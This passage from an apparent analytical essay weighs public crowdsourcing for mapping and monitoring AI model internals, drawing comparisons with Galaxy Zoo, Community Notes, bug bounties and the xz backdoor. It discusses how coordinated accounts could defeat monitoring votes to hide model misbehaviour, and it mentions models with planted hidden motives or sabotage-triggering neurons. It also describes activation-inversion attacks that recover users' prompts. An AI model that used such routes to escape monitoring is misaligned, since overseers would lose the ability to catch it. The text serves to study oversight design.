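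Choosing better raters might help more than adding more of them. Oikarinen's raters were in the United States and had a long record of approved work, yet they often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.40 in the test with known answers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the paper's authors rated a sample of images for the same neurons, and their agreement was 0.77.

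### When almost everything is harmless

Suppose annotators are looking for a harmful property present in 1% of passages, and each is wrong 23% of the time. The first two say yes and the third says no. The probability that a passage has the property and gets those votes is 0.01 × 0.77² × 0.23, or about 0.0014. The probability that it lacks the property and gets the same votes is 0.99 × 0.23² × 0.77, or about 0.0403. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the passage has the property is 0.0014 ÷ (0.0014 + 0.0403), or about 3%, but majority voting would accept it as a real case.

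| Votes for "yes" | Chance it is real if annotators err 13% of the time | Chance it is real if they err 23% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 6% | 3% |
| 3 of 3 | 75% | 27% |
| 4 of 4 | 95% | 56% |

Even four unanimous votes would leave real doubt at the higher error rate, because harmless passages are so common. Among 10,000 passages, a majority of three would flag about 87 of the 100 real cases, but also about 1,330 harmless ones.

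A mapping project can avoid much of this problem because it chooses what annotators see. To check a label, it can show them a set of passages, half of which activate the neuron. In monitoring, the cases depend on what the model and its users do, and far fewer than 1% should involve serious misbehaviour.

Suppose a company's models produce a million passages a day, and 100 of them contain misbehaviour. A majority vote among three people would catch 87 of these and raise about 134,000 false alarms. Requiring at least 12 yes votes out of 15 would cut the false alarms to about five a day and catch 53 real cases. That would be an excellent filter, but it would require 15 million judgements a day. At Oikarinen's price of $0.004 per judgement, this would cost $60,000 a day, and a passage of text takes longer to judge than a picture. Dropping passages after several early "no" votes would save much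 of this money but might miss more real cases.

Low base rates also make lazy annotators look good. If 1% of items show misbehaviour, someone who answers "harmless" every time will be right 99% of the time. A monitoring scheme that rewarded accuracy would favour that person over a colleague who caught every real case but raised false alarms on 2% of items. Test sets therefore need to contain a much higher proportion of misbehaviour than real traffic does.

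All these figures depend on people making mistakes independently. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends this assumption for crowd work on the grounds that participants usually don't know one another and live far apart. But strangers can share a misconception, as readers of chains of thought did in Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg's experiment.

Extra votes don't correct mistakes that almost every annotator makes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 passages are real cases, and 2% of the harmless ones look suspicious to almost everyone, perhaps because the model uses a sinister-sounding word in an ordinary sense. That would produce 198 false alarms however many people voted. Even if annotators caught every real case, only about a third of the flags would be right. Training annotators to recognise the misleading word would help more than recruiting more people who misread it.

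### Accounts that vote together

A company might want to hide an embarrassing finding about its own model or invent one about a rival's. If volunteers choose their own items, five cooperating accounts can win any vote among nine. Random assignment makes this much harder. A group that controls 20% of accounts will have a majority of the nine votes on an item only about 2% of the time, and a group that controls 30% will have one about 10% of the time.

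However, the group doesn't need five of its own accounts among the nine annotators, because some honest annotators will vote its way by mistake. If honest annotators are wrong 23% of the time, a majority of nine gets 3.5% of items wrong without the group. If the group controls 20% of the accounts and always votes for the wrong answer, the majority's error rate rises to 23%, and with 30% of the accounts it rises to 40%. A group that used a fifth of the accounts to hide misbehaviour would succeed in almost a quarter of real cases.

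Software that estimates reliability can catch clumsy saboteurs. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) describes a simulation in which up to 40 saboteurs joined 40 ordinary workers and five experts. The best statistical methods kept their accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35% of the workers, although the results became more erratic. Weighted majority voting is meant to improve on a simple majority vote, but it did worse once saboteurs reached about 30%.

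Coordination is harder to detect, because these methods judge people largely by how often they agree with others. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* describes Dawid and Skene's approach as "a popularity contest for labels". Two honest annotators who are each wrong 23% of the time will agree on about 65% of yes-or-no questions, while two accounts following the same instructions will agree on all of them and so may appear more reliable. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) left such collusion for future work, but warned that a large enough group could severely damage methods that don't use questions with known answers.

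*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) tries to identify hostile annotators from their answers alone. It assumes that honest annotators make independent mistakes and do better than chance, while hostile ones can depart from this pattern in any way. But a patient group could build excellent records by answering honestly for months, then lie only about the one behaviour it wants to hide.

Fake accounts are cheap to create. Many websites require new users to confirm a code sent by text message, but *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes a thriving market in these confirmations. The University of Cambridge now tracks their prices on more than 500 platforms, and Min (2025) reported in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds* that one can cost as little as eight cents. At that price, someone could spend $200 to add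 2,500 fake accounts to a project with 10,000 real volunteers, and so control 20% of all accounts. Running the accounts convincingly would cost more, but requiring confirmation by text message isn't enough to keep them out.

Paid online surveys already show signs of possible coordination. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey run on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Closely related internet addresses appeared among 40.8% of participants on MTurk and none on Prolific. Such addresses don't prove that one person was behind several accounts, because they can have innocent explanations, such as a shared office.

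### Annotators who use AI

A paid annotator may also get a chatbot to do the work. The project then pays more for the chatbot's opinion than it would by asking the chatbot directly. Votes from annotators who consult the same chatbot are also not independent, so five of them can form a majority of nine while contributing only one opinion. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers were more alike in meaning than the rest, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.35.

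The best evidence on how often crowd workers submit AI-assisted answers comes from their chat histories. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with records of their work on Prolific. About 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they used it for only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. That share did not detectably increase between December 2022 and February 2026. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The study didn't include histories from other chatbots, so the true rate could be higher.

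Other studies have found much worse problems on MTurk, where Oikarinen recruited raters. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use by 83.7% of their 49 participants there, compared with 8% of 50 on Prolific. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave the same tests to participants on seven platforms and to volunteers they had met in person and so knew to be human. About 41% of MTurk participants failed at least one of the five best tests, compared with 6% on Prolific and 2.4% of the volunteers. Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers at the end of July 2026.

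AI does not cause all of those failures. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, surveyed 5,200 respondents on ten platforms and detected automated participants in 11% to 16% of MTurk responses and 1% or less elsewhere. Most of these looked more like older bots that fill in forms badly than like modern AI agents. The difference in quality between human respondents on different platforms was several times larger than the effect of AI. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector, which outsiders cannot test, an objection the political scientist Sean Westwood raised in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. But Zhang and colleagues, who used their own tests, also found the lowest failure rate on Prolific.

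These studies mostly cover surveys, and people may be more tempted to use a chatbot for labelling because they have to summarise many passages. In an earlier experiment that Xu and Malkin cite, an estimated 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used AI to summarise text. Volunteers have no financial reason to do this, although a leaderboard might tempt some of them.

Ordinary checks don't stop people from using AI to answer surveys. Survey designers often include attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. AI systems now pass these almost every time, according to Westwood's results, described in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026). *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that software can detect answers written entirely by AI, and some that AI has only revised. But when an AI agent completed the whole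 survey in the character of a particular person, existing detectors did little better than chance. A new method that looks for patterns across all of a respondent's answers did better, but still made many mistakes.

Many labelling tasks also call for a click instead of a sentence, and Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't examine choices, ratings or other short, fixed answers. Such answers appeared in about half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found. Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the instructions had clearly prohibited AI.

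Blocking one method of cheating can produce worse answers. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, suspected AI use fell, though it was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of responses were now useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* and found that 44% had noticed AI use in their own crowdsourced data. Half of those didn't know what precautions to take.

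Zhang and colleagues had more success with tests based on differences between how people and machines work, such as typing rhythm. These caught every agent whose designer hadn't seen the tests, but they never caught an agent whose designer had full knowledge of them. That agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so nobody would use it to earn money, but a company or government trying to discredit an AI model might be willing to pay that much.

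### What the defences cost in openness

Random assignment is probably the most useful defence against coordinated voting, because it creates so much work for an attacker. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated an attack on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. Lifting the fifth-ranked model to first place took about 3,100 dishonest votes, but the attacker had to take part in 206,000 comparisons to cast them because the site picks the models at random.

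Random assignment also stops honest people from choosing items they know about. A nurse who would recognise a group of drug names might get forty neurons that respond to punctuation, and someone who noticed a suspicious passage couldn't follow it to the next one. A project could let people explore freely and propose labels for anything, but count only votes on items it had assigned. This would keep most of the protection while restricting honest people much less.

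Identity checks make fake accounts expensive. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says the company uses "bank-grade ID verification" and more than 50 other screening checks, which may partly explain why Prolific does well in comparisons. Neuronpedia, by contrast, suggests that users sign up with a throwaway account. Identity checks would exclude people without suitable documents, and an employee of an AI company might not want her name attached to a finding about her employer's model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* warns that people may also behave differently without anonymity. A wealthy attacker could still hire thousands of people with genuine documents.

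A project can also recruit widely and keep only the people who do well. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) recommend this for online studies in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*. Sehgal and colleagues' finding that a few workers made most of the assisted submissions is a good argument for it. Removing the 5% of workers with the most assisted submissions would have cut their share of all submissions from 1% to 0.4%. But a group selected this way is closer to a panel of inspectors than to the public. Selecting people by how often they agree with others will also remove useful dissenters, such as the volunteer who noticed that a "Colorado" neuron sometimes responds to tornadoes.

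Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests so that nobody can prepare for them. But if a secret test excluded a volunteer, she could not tell whether she had made mistakes or the organisers disliked her findings. An independent auditor could examine the tests in confidence, but volunteers would then have to trust the auditor.

Experts can settle disputes that votes can't, much as a company's security staff verify reports submitted for bug bounties. But they couldn't review every disagreement, because three annotators who are each wrong 23% of the time would split on about 53% of items. Reviewing only flagged items would reduce the work. In the example with 10,000 passages and a 1% base rate, experts would have about 1,400 flags to review. At five minutes each, they would need about 118 hours to find 87 real cases. The experts would also make the final decisions,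 so it would matter a great deal whether the developer chose them.

Some claims can be tested without a vote. If a volunteer says that a neuron in an open-weight model promotes the word "Austin", anyone with the right software can change the neuron's activation and check whether the model becomes more or less likely to produce that word. The result doesn't depend on who made the claim or how many accounts support it. A project could ask people who raise alarms to provide a test of this kind, which would make fake accounts of little use. But most untrained volunteers couldn't design one, and with a closed model only the developer and people it had given access could run it.

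## What other mass review efforts have shown

Apart from the Neuronpedia game, hardly anyone has asked the public to label a model's internals, and there is no established public scheme for watching them. But other fields have used large groups of reviewers for years. Mapping a model's internals most resembles Galaxy Zoo, in which volunteers classify galaxies, and FlyWire, whose members corrected an AI-made map of a fly's brain. Watching them most resembles a Texas scheme in which volunteers monitored border cameras online. Community Notes on X, open-source code review and bug bounties each resemble both in some ways.

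### Sorting galaxies

According to *Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy* (2014), the astronomer Chris Lintott and a small group started Galaxy Zoo in 2007 to classify galaxies photographed by the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. Volunteers judged from an image whether a galaxy was elliptical or spiral and which way a spiral's arms turned, or they could answer that they didn't know. About 100,000 people made more than 40 million classifications in the first phase, according to *The Eighth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2011).

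To catch mistakes, the project had as many as 80 volunteers classify the same image and combined their votes. The first results, in *Galaxy Zoo* (2008), agreed with professional astronomers' catalogues more than 90% of the time in most comparisons. The volunteers agreed with one astronomer's catalogue of spiral galaxies on the direction of the arms in 99.6% of cases. The researchers rechecked the ten disagreements and found that the astronomer was wrong in every one.

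That comparison left out many of the difficult galaxies. About one in eight of the 2,834 galaxies the astronomer had listed was missing from the volunteers' "clean" sample, which contained only galaxies on which they largely agreed. Volunteers later answered more detailed questions about 304,122 galaxies, and *Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013) compared the clean cases with two expert catalogues. Agreement was 95% or higher on galaxies with a bar of stars across the centre. For galaxies with rings, it was 92% with one catalogue and about 83% with the other.

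*Radio Galaxy Zoo* (2015) describes a harder task, matching radio emissions with the galaxies that produced them. The organisers gave volunteers and ten experts the same 100 examples, including many difficult ones by design. The two groups' most popular answers matched on 74 of them. Most of the disagreements involved complicated images, or images on which the experts agreed with each other more than the volunteers did.

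A mapping project would probably show a similar pattern, with good labels for a feature that responds to Dallas and poor ones for a neuron with several minor functions. Its organizers could also publish the annotators' vote counts, as Galaxy Zoo did for each galaxy. Users could then avoid labels that divided the annotators, although even a unanimous label can be incomplete.

Software has since taken over much of the classifying. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021) describes an AI model trained on volunteers' votes, whose predictions were about as accurate as asking ten volunteers. MILAN was similarly trained on crowdworkers' descriptions to label neurons. In both cases people were most useful for providing training examples, which takes far fewer of them than labelling everything. Volunteers can also notice things that nobody asked about, as when those at Radio Galaxy Zoo picked out at least one source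 with an unusual shape.

### Correcting a map of a fly's brain

In FlyWire, AI software traced the neurons in an adult female fly's brain, following each one from slice to slice through electron microscope images of thin slices of the brain. It made many mistakes, such as cutting off a neuron's branches or merging two neurons into one. People then inspected the traced shapes and repaired them.

Crowds did less of this work than the project's reputation might suggest. According to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, fly research laboratories did much of the early proofreading, mainly on the neurons they were studying. Central teams at Princeton and Cambridge later corrected most of the remaining neurons, with help from citizen scientists around the world. *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that human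 annotators made more than 1.3 million edits. Software alone located the brain's roughly 130 million synapses, the connections between neurons.

Related projects have also relied on trained people. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* describes a map of a male fly's nervous system that 29 expert proofreaders corrected over three years, an estimated 44 person-years of work. *Eyewire II*, which maps a mouse's retina, is open to any laboratory that applies and accepts its principles, and more than 30 have joined. The project trains the laboratories' members before they start, and specialists produce the reference answers.

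Eyewire II's approach would suit mapping well because it admits people whom the project's founders did not choose but makes sure they are competent. With this approach, a project does not have to choose between an anonymous crowd and six inspectors with confidentiality agreements.

The comparison between fly neurons and artificial neurons is weaker. A fly's neuron is a physical object, so a proofreader who doubts a connection can go back to the images and follow the cell. FlyWire mainly produces a diagram of which neurons connect to which, and nobody needs volunteers to make one for an AI model, because the model's weights already record every connection exactly. A project to map an AI model has to work out what each part does, which a wiring diagram alone does not show for flies either.

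### Notes that opponents agree on

Community Notes lets users of X add context to misleading posts. A contributor writes a short note, usually with a link to a source, and other contributors rate it. Newcomers can only rate notes until they have helped five reach a verdict, according to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system in several languages. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, report in *Gaming Consensus* (2026) that the system had collected 1.85 million notes and 126.9 million ratings by January 2025.

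A note needs support from people who usually disagree. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an earlier version of the system, introduced this "bridging" approach. Software predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be, fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and iₙ is the note's helpfulness. The software estimates the viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, without asking anyone about politics. X normally shows the note only if iₙ reaches 0.40.

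Suppose the average rating is 0.5 and contributors belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Ninety people from the first camp rate a note helpful (1), and ten from the second rate it unhelpful (0). If the note's viewpoint is 0.5, the formula predicts every rating correctly: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the first camp and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. The note's helpfulness is therefore zero, despite 90% approval. If all 100 people rate it helpful, viewpoint can't explain the result, and the note's helpfulness is 0.5. The real software also holds scores down until it has enough ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that this works roughly as follows:

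helpfulness = s × k ÷ (k + 9)

In this formula, k is the number of ratings and s is how much higher they are, on average, than expected from the raters' generosity and viewpoints. A note with an s of 0.8 needs nine ratings to reach 0.40, while one with an s of 0.6 needs 18.

X displays few of its Community Notes. In January 2025, 7.9% had the status "helpful" and 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 437,396 notes and found that X had displayed 10.0% of them at some point. Of those, 30.2% later disappeared, so about 7% of all notes stayed up. Once a note was visible, contributors whose views differed from its author's gave it more negative ratings, which contributed substantially to the disappearances.

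The notes are also slow. Laprevotte cites an average of 26 hours between a post and its note, and research suggesting that about 80% of the engagement with the post has happened by then. Notes are often delayed because they get too little attention from raters. Laprevotte looked at older notes whose early ratings were good enough but too few, and found that 44.3% received no further ratings from established raters after their first day. In a replay of past data, an alternative rule would have published nearly 36,000 more notes, but it would have published the notes that X also published a median of only 0.9 hours sooner. Meta, which uses a similar system, publishes 6% of proposed notes.

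In return for these delays, X gets notes that people can mostly trust. In a study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes they examined to be accurate. A mapping project might accept such delays for the sake of accuracy, but a monitoring project could not wait 26 hours to warn that an agent was breaking into a server.

Bridging would also be harder to apply to a model's internals. It works on X because political disagreements follow a pattern that software can learn. Disagreements about what a neuron does may follow no such pattern, and if people all misread a chain of thought in the same way, the software will count that as broad agreement. Bridging might help with disputes between a company's supporters and its critics, since a flag that both sides found convincing would deserve more attention. However, Selvam and colleagues showed in simulations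 that coordinated accounts can fake such agreement.

### Code that anyone can read

Advocates of open-source software have long argued that publishing code makes it safer, because many readers will find more flaws than a few. But public code can go unread for decades, or its readers can miss the problem. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted ordinary internet connections. Claude found it in a series of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

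Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old. Reviewers had read the code, and researchers had run the program on millions of random video files to see whether it would crash. The flaw appeared only when one frame of video had 65,536 slices, whereas ordinary video uses a handful. To find it by reading the code, a person would have had to notice that two normally unrelated numbers could become equal.

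A flaw that someone has planted is even harder to find by reading. In March 2024 the developer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Freund (2024) explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that logins to some test machines were using too much computing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and reported the backdoor about five weeks after the first compromised version came out, before most Linux users had installed it.

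Reading the public code would probably not have revealed the backdoor, as Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) pointed out. Most of it was in two files disguised as test data, and the instructions that activated it appeared only in the packages that people downloaded. Freund thought the person who added the files, a trusted contributor to the project, was probably responsible.

Both advocates and sceptics of public review can cite this case. Thousands of potential readers missed the backdoor, and Freund, who was "not a security researcher", found it by noticing odd behaviour. But he could take the software apart without asking permission because it was open. The difference between the repository and the download is especially relevant to AI models, because the copy that annotators examine may also differ from the one customers use.

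### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that allowed attackers to run their own code on some servers. PHP runs about seven in ten websites, and the flaws affected every version since 2012. Researchers working with AI models had discovered the full danger that summer, but experts had nearly discovered it two years earlier.

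Mihail Kirov was one of five people who spent 57 days auditing PHP in 2024. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, Kirov describes what they missed. The auditors found a way to crash PHP and suspected that there was more to it, but they reported only that an attacker could knock a website offline. Kirov has since worked out that their test would have revealed the serious version of the flaw if they had changed three characters, added 923 characters of filler and used a different type of server. The server they used hid the danger by shutting down the damaged process at once.

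More auditors using the same server would have seen the same harmless crash. An expert in writing attacks who used the other type of server would have helped more than a hundred extra readers. This supports the idea that a varied group finds more than a uniform one, but the variety that mattered was in methods and equipment.

A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the deeper flaw while fixing a problem from the audit, but work on a fix stalled. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team considered several fixes and found that each would have broken something else or created new risks. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, and nobody had yet built a working attack. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". Serious work resumed on August 11, 2026, when OpenAI and the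 security firm Calif independently reported the same underlying problem. A third company, Wiz, reported another way to exploit it later that month.

After the emergency release, PHP had to fix seven more critical flaws in November, one of them left over from an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). An annotation project could face the same difficulty if volunteers found dangerous behaviour that a model's developer didn't know how to remove.

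### Paying for flaws

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report a genuine security flaw. The project behind curl, a popular data transfer tool, started one in April 2019 and closed it on January 31, 2026, largely because of AI-written submissions. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the closure in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". He has also said that the underlying problem is people, who use AI to produce reports with little effort and label them critical in the hope of a reward.

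Stenberg had tried milder remedies first. He used a form to ask people whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. People the project banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Bounties normally pay only for confirmed flaws, but that doesn't discourage bad reports when each one takes a minute to generate and the sender loses nothing if it fails. A project that paid volunteers for confirmed findings about a model would have the same problem, especially since anyone can copy an alarming sentence from an AI-written description of an activation.

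Between July 1 and mid-October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that described something harmless, duplicated another report or couldn't be reproduced (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). That is about seven closed reports for each published vulnerability, although some of the duplicates were presumably correct. The team welcomes AI-written reports if the sender has reproduced the problem on a working copy of PHP. It also uses AI to help group and test reports, but a person makes every decision.

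Reproducing reported flaws is a good way to filter them because software can often confirm a flaw automatically. Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's makers 112 reports of memory errors found by an earlier Claude model, and every one was real. A standard tool had shown that each error happened. No comparable tool can confirm that an activation represents an intention to deceive.

The most detailed proposal for bringing these practices to AI is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues. They recommend standard forms for reporting AI flaws and rules for researchers who look for them. They also want developers to run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw, including ones outside traditional computer security, and to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Because a flaw in one company's model may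 also exist in another's, they propose a way to send reports to everyone affected.

Longpre and colleagues focus mainly on flaws that people can find by using an AI system, so their proposal isn't an argument for public access to activations. Their standard form could still be useful for reporting findings about internals. A volunteer who thought she had found a neuron that triggers sabotage could give the model's exact version, the passages that activate the neuron, and the effect of switching it off. Reviewers could then test the claim on an open-weight model in minutes. Legal protection alone would not let outsiders collect this evidence from a closed model.

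### Watching the Texas border

In 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry promised to line the border with Mexico with hundreds of cameras and let the public watch the footage online. Anyone could log in and report a suspected smuggler or illegal crossing by e-mail. Burnett (2009) reported in *A New Way to Patrol the Texas Border Virtually* that more than 43,000 people were watching by February 2009. WUSF (2009) profiled one of them, a truck driver who liked the feeling of helping the police, and described the work as "hours of tedium" with occasional interruptions.

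In their first month, the border cameras brought in about 1,500 e-mails, which led to one drug seizure and three arrests. These figures come from *Border cameras net 2 million hits, 1 drug bust, 6 illegal entries*, a news story reposted by a state senator who opposed the cameras. According to progress reports obtained by the Texas Tribune (2010), officials had expected 1,200 arrests and 50,000 incident reports in 2008, but the cameras produced three arrests and eight incident reports.

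Part of the shortfall was due to a lack of cameras, not to the volunteers. The programme installed only 13 of the 200 it had planned for that year. A target scaled down to 13 cameras would still have been 78 arrests. By early 2010 the state had spent $4 million for 29 cameras and a total of 26 arrests, or about $153,800 per arrest. Perry's office had meanwhile replaced arrests in the programme's goals with easier measures, such as the number of sightings that volunteers reported. Volunteers reported 318 sightings in the second half of 2009.

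Nobody knows how many crossings the volunteers missed, so it's unclear how attentive they were. There is clearer evidence that many officers couldn't use their reports. The sheriff of Hidalgo County told the Texas Tribune that his department lacked the staff to answer hundreds of calls and that he wouldn't trust untrained observers. In neighbouring Cameron County, the sheriff had seen smugglers load 1,000 pounds of marijuana into a car and leave within 29 seconds. Both sheriffs refused to take part. Perry's office maintained that the cameras also deterred crime, which arrest figures wouldn't measure.

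### How well the comparisons fit

Five questions help show which of these records are most informative about AI models. The last two rows give the answers for mapping and watching.

| Effort | Can an answer be checked? | Can items be judged separately? | Is the target rare? | Does anyone gain from wrong answers? | Is the material secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | Yes, against experts' answers | Yes | Mostly not | Hardly anyone | No |
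| FlyWire | Yes, against the brain images | Partly, because neurons touch | No, software errors are common | Hardly anyone | No |
| Community Notes | Often, against cited sources | Yes | No, contributors pick suspect posts | Yes, political groups | No |
| Open-source code review | Usually, by running the code | Often not | Yes | Yes, attackers | No, except unfixed flaws |
| Bug bounties | Usually, by reproducing the flaw | Mostly | Yes | Yes, people seeking rewards | Often, until there is a fix |
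| Texas border cameras | Only if officers arrive in time | Mostly | Yes | Yes, smugglers | No |
| Mapping a model | Partly, by testing the label | Partly | Not for ordinary concepts | Sometimes | Only for closed models |
| Watching a model | Seldom from outside | Often not | Yes | Yes | Usually |

Mapping ordinary concepts in an open-weight model is fairly similar to Galaxy Zoo. The concepts are common, few people would bother to lie about a neuron that responds to Texan cities, and anyone can test a label on new text. The comparison is weakest on expert agreement (the first column). Experts can look at a galaxy and agree that it has a bar, but Tigges, Liu and their colleagues still disagree about how many meanings a typical neuron has. Galaxy Zoo's accuracy is also an optimistic benchmark, since the project became famous partly because it worked.

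Searching a fixed model for something dangerous is still mapping, but it has more in common with code review. The target is rare, somebody may have hidden it, and its parts may look innocent when examined one at a time. Each of the test files in xz looked like a damaged or compressed file, as a compression tool's test files should. A volunteer who labelled one neuron of a hidden mechanism could likewise mistake it for something harmless. The PHP audit suggests that such a search needs people who will try different methods, and that they should record what they suspect but can't prove.

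Watching AI systems combines the difficulties of the Texas cameras with those of Community Notes. Volunteers would face long stretches of harmless material, and some accounts would have a reason to mislead. But a developer has some advantages over a Texas sheriff. It can pause an agent with a command, while a deputy has to drive to the river. It can also save everything the model did, so that a second reader can check a flag later, and use software to remove most of the harmless text before anyone sees it. These advantages depend on the developer, and a company that ignored its volunteers would get no more from them than the sheriffs who refused to use the cameras.

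Bug bounties most resemble a third arrangement, in which people investigate a model when they choose and report only what they find. Nobody has to read everything, and a skilled person can spend a month on one suspicion. Unlike a rota of watchers, this arrangement isn't designed to catch every incident. It also needs paid staff to sort the reports. PHP's volunteers and contractors struggled to do this even for software whose failures are easy to demonstrate.

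Reviewers can look directly at all six kinds of material, including galaxies, traced brain cells, posts, lines of code and a man crossing a river. But they see a model's activations only through example passages or AI-written descriptions, and even a readable chain of thought can mislead them about what affected the answer.

Reviewers of a model also have few real examples to learn from. Galaxy Zoo's organisers could compare volunteers with experts on thousands of galaxies, and security researchers can study decades of confirmed flaws. Researchers deliberately planted many of the best-understood hidden motives in AI models, and a motive that arose by accident might look quite different.

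## What is given away when internals are shown

Showing a language model's internals to the public can cause harm in a way that showing pictures of galaxies does not, because the internals may include a patient's question to a chatbot, reasoning that a competitor could copy, or dangerous information that the model left out of its answer.

### Users' words

Most annotation tools show the text next to the activations, so people who label neurons using real conversations also read those conversations. A company could hide the text and show only the activations, but research since 2025 suggests this would protect users poorly.

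Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in language models of the standard design, two different prompts almost never produce the same activations. If s and s′ are prompts and r(s) is the list of activations on the last token of s, then

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s) ≠ r(s′)

with probability 1, provided that the model started from random numbers and learned by the usual method. The researchers also compared 100,000 prompts with one another, about five billion pairs, and found no two with the same activations.

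The activations contain the whole prompt, and a program called SIPIT can extract it. Suppose someone gets one layer's activations for the Dallas sentence. SIPIT runs the model on possible first tokens until one of them, "Fact", matches the first token's activations. It then tries tokens after "Fact" until the colon matches, and continues to the end of the sentence. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so guessing all ten tokens at once would mean choosing among roughly 10⁵¹ sentences, while guessing one token at a time takes at most 1.3 million trials. SIPIT makes educated guesses and on average tried only 0.21% of the vocabulary for each token, which would be about 2,700 trials for the whole sentence.

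In tests on GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts exactly, taking about 28 seconds for each 20-token prompt. On a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, it also made no mistakes, taking about nine minutes for each 10-token prompt.

The method is demanding because it requires the full list of activations at every token and the ability to run the model. Anyone can run an open-weight model, but for a closed model, an outsider would need a service like NDIF to run it for them.

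Partial leaks are still revealing. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes training a second model to reconstruct the meaning of a prompt, rather than its exact words, from the activations on a single token. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that older programs of this kind became much less accurate on long text. But in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) concluded that the activations of GPT-2's last layer are "as sensitive as the original text".

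Adding random noise to the activations is an obvious defence. SIPIT still works if the noise is less than half the distance between the two most similar candidates, and stronger noise can prevent exact recovery. However, the attacks that *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) tested on medical dialogues and requests for coding help could still recover text with a similar meaning, even when the noise badly damaged the model's performance.

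A single neuron's activation reveals much less. Nobody can reconstruct a sentence from one value, such as 3.2, although a feature labelled "references to the city of Dallas" does reveal a topic when it fires. Plain-English descriptions of internals are riskier, because an AI judge can use them to pick out a passage's true continuation almost every time. A volunteer might learn about a user's illness from one of these descriptions without seeing the user's text.

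Data protection law has not yet adapted to this. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a model's weights are not personal data, because training turns text into abstract numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this reasoning doesn't cover the activations a model computes while someone is using it. They want companies that store or send activations to treat them like the prompts themselves.

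Mapping a model's internals can avoid exposing private conversations by using public text, but monitoring a model in use can't. Consent only partly helps, because a user who lets a company train on her chats hasn't necessarily agreed to let ten thousand strangers read them. The people she discusses, such as a sister going through a divorce, haven't consented at all.

### What a competitor could learn

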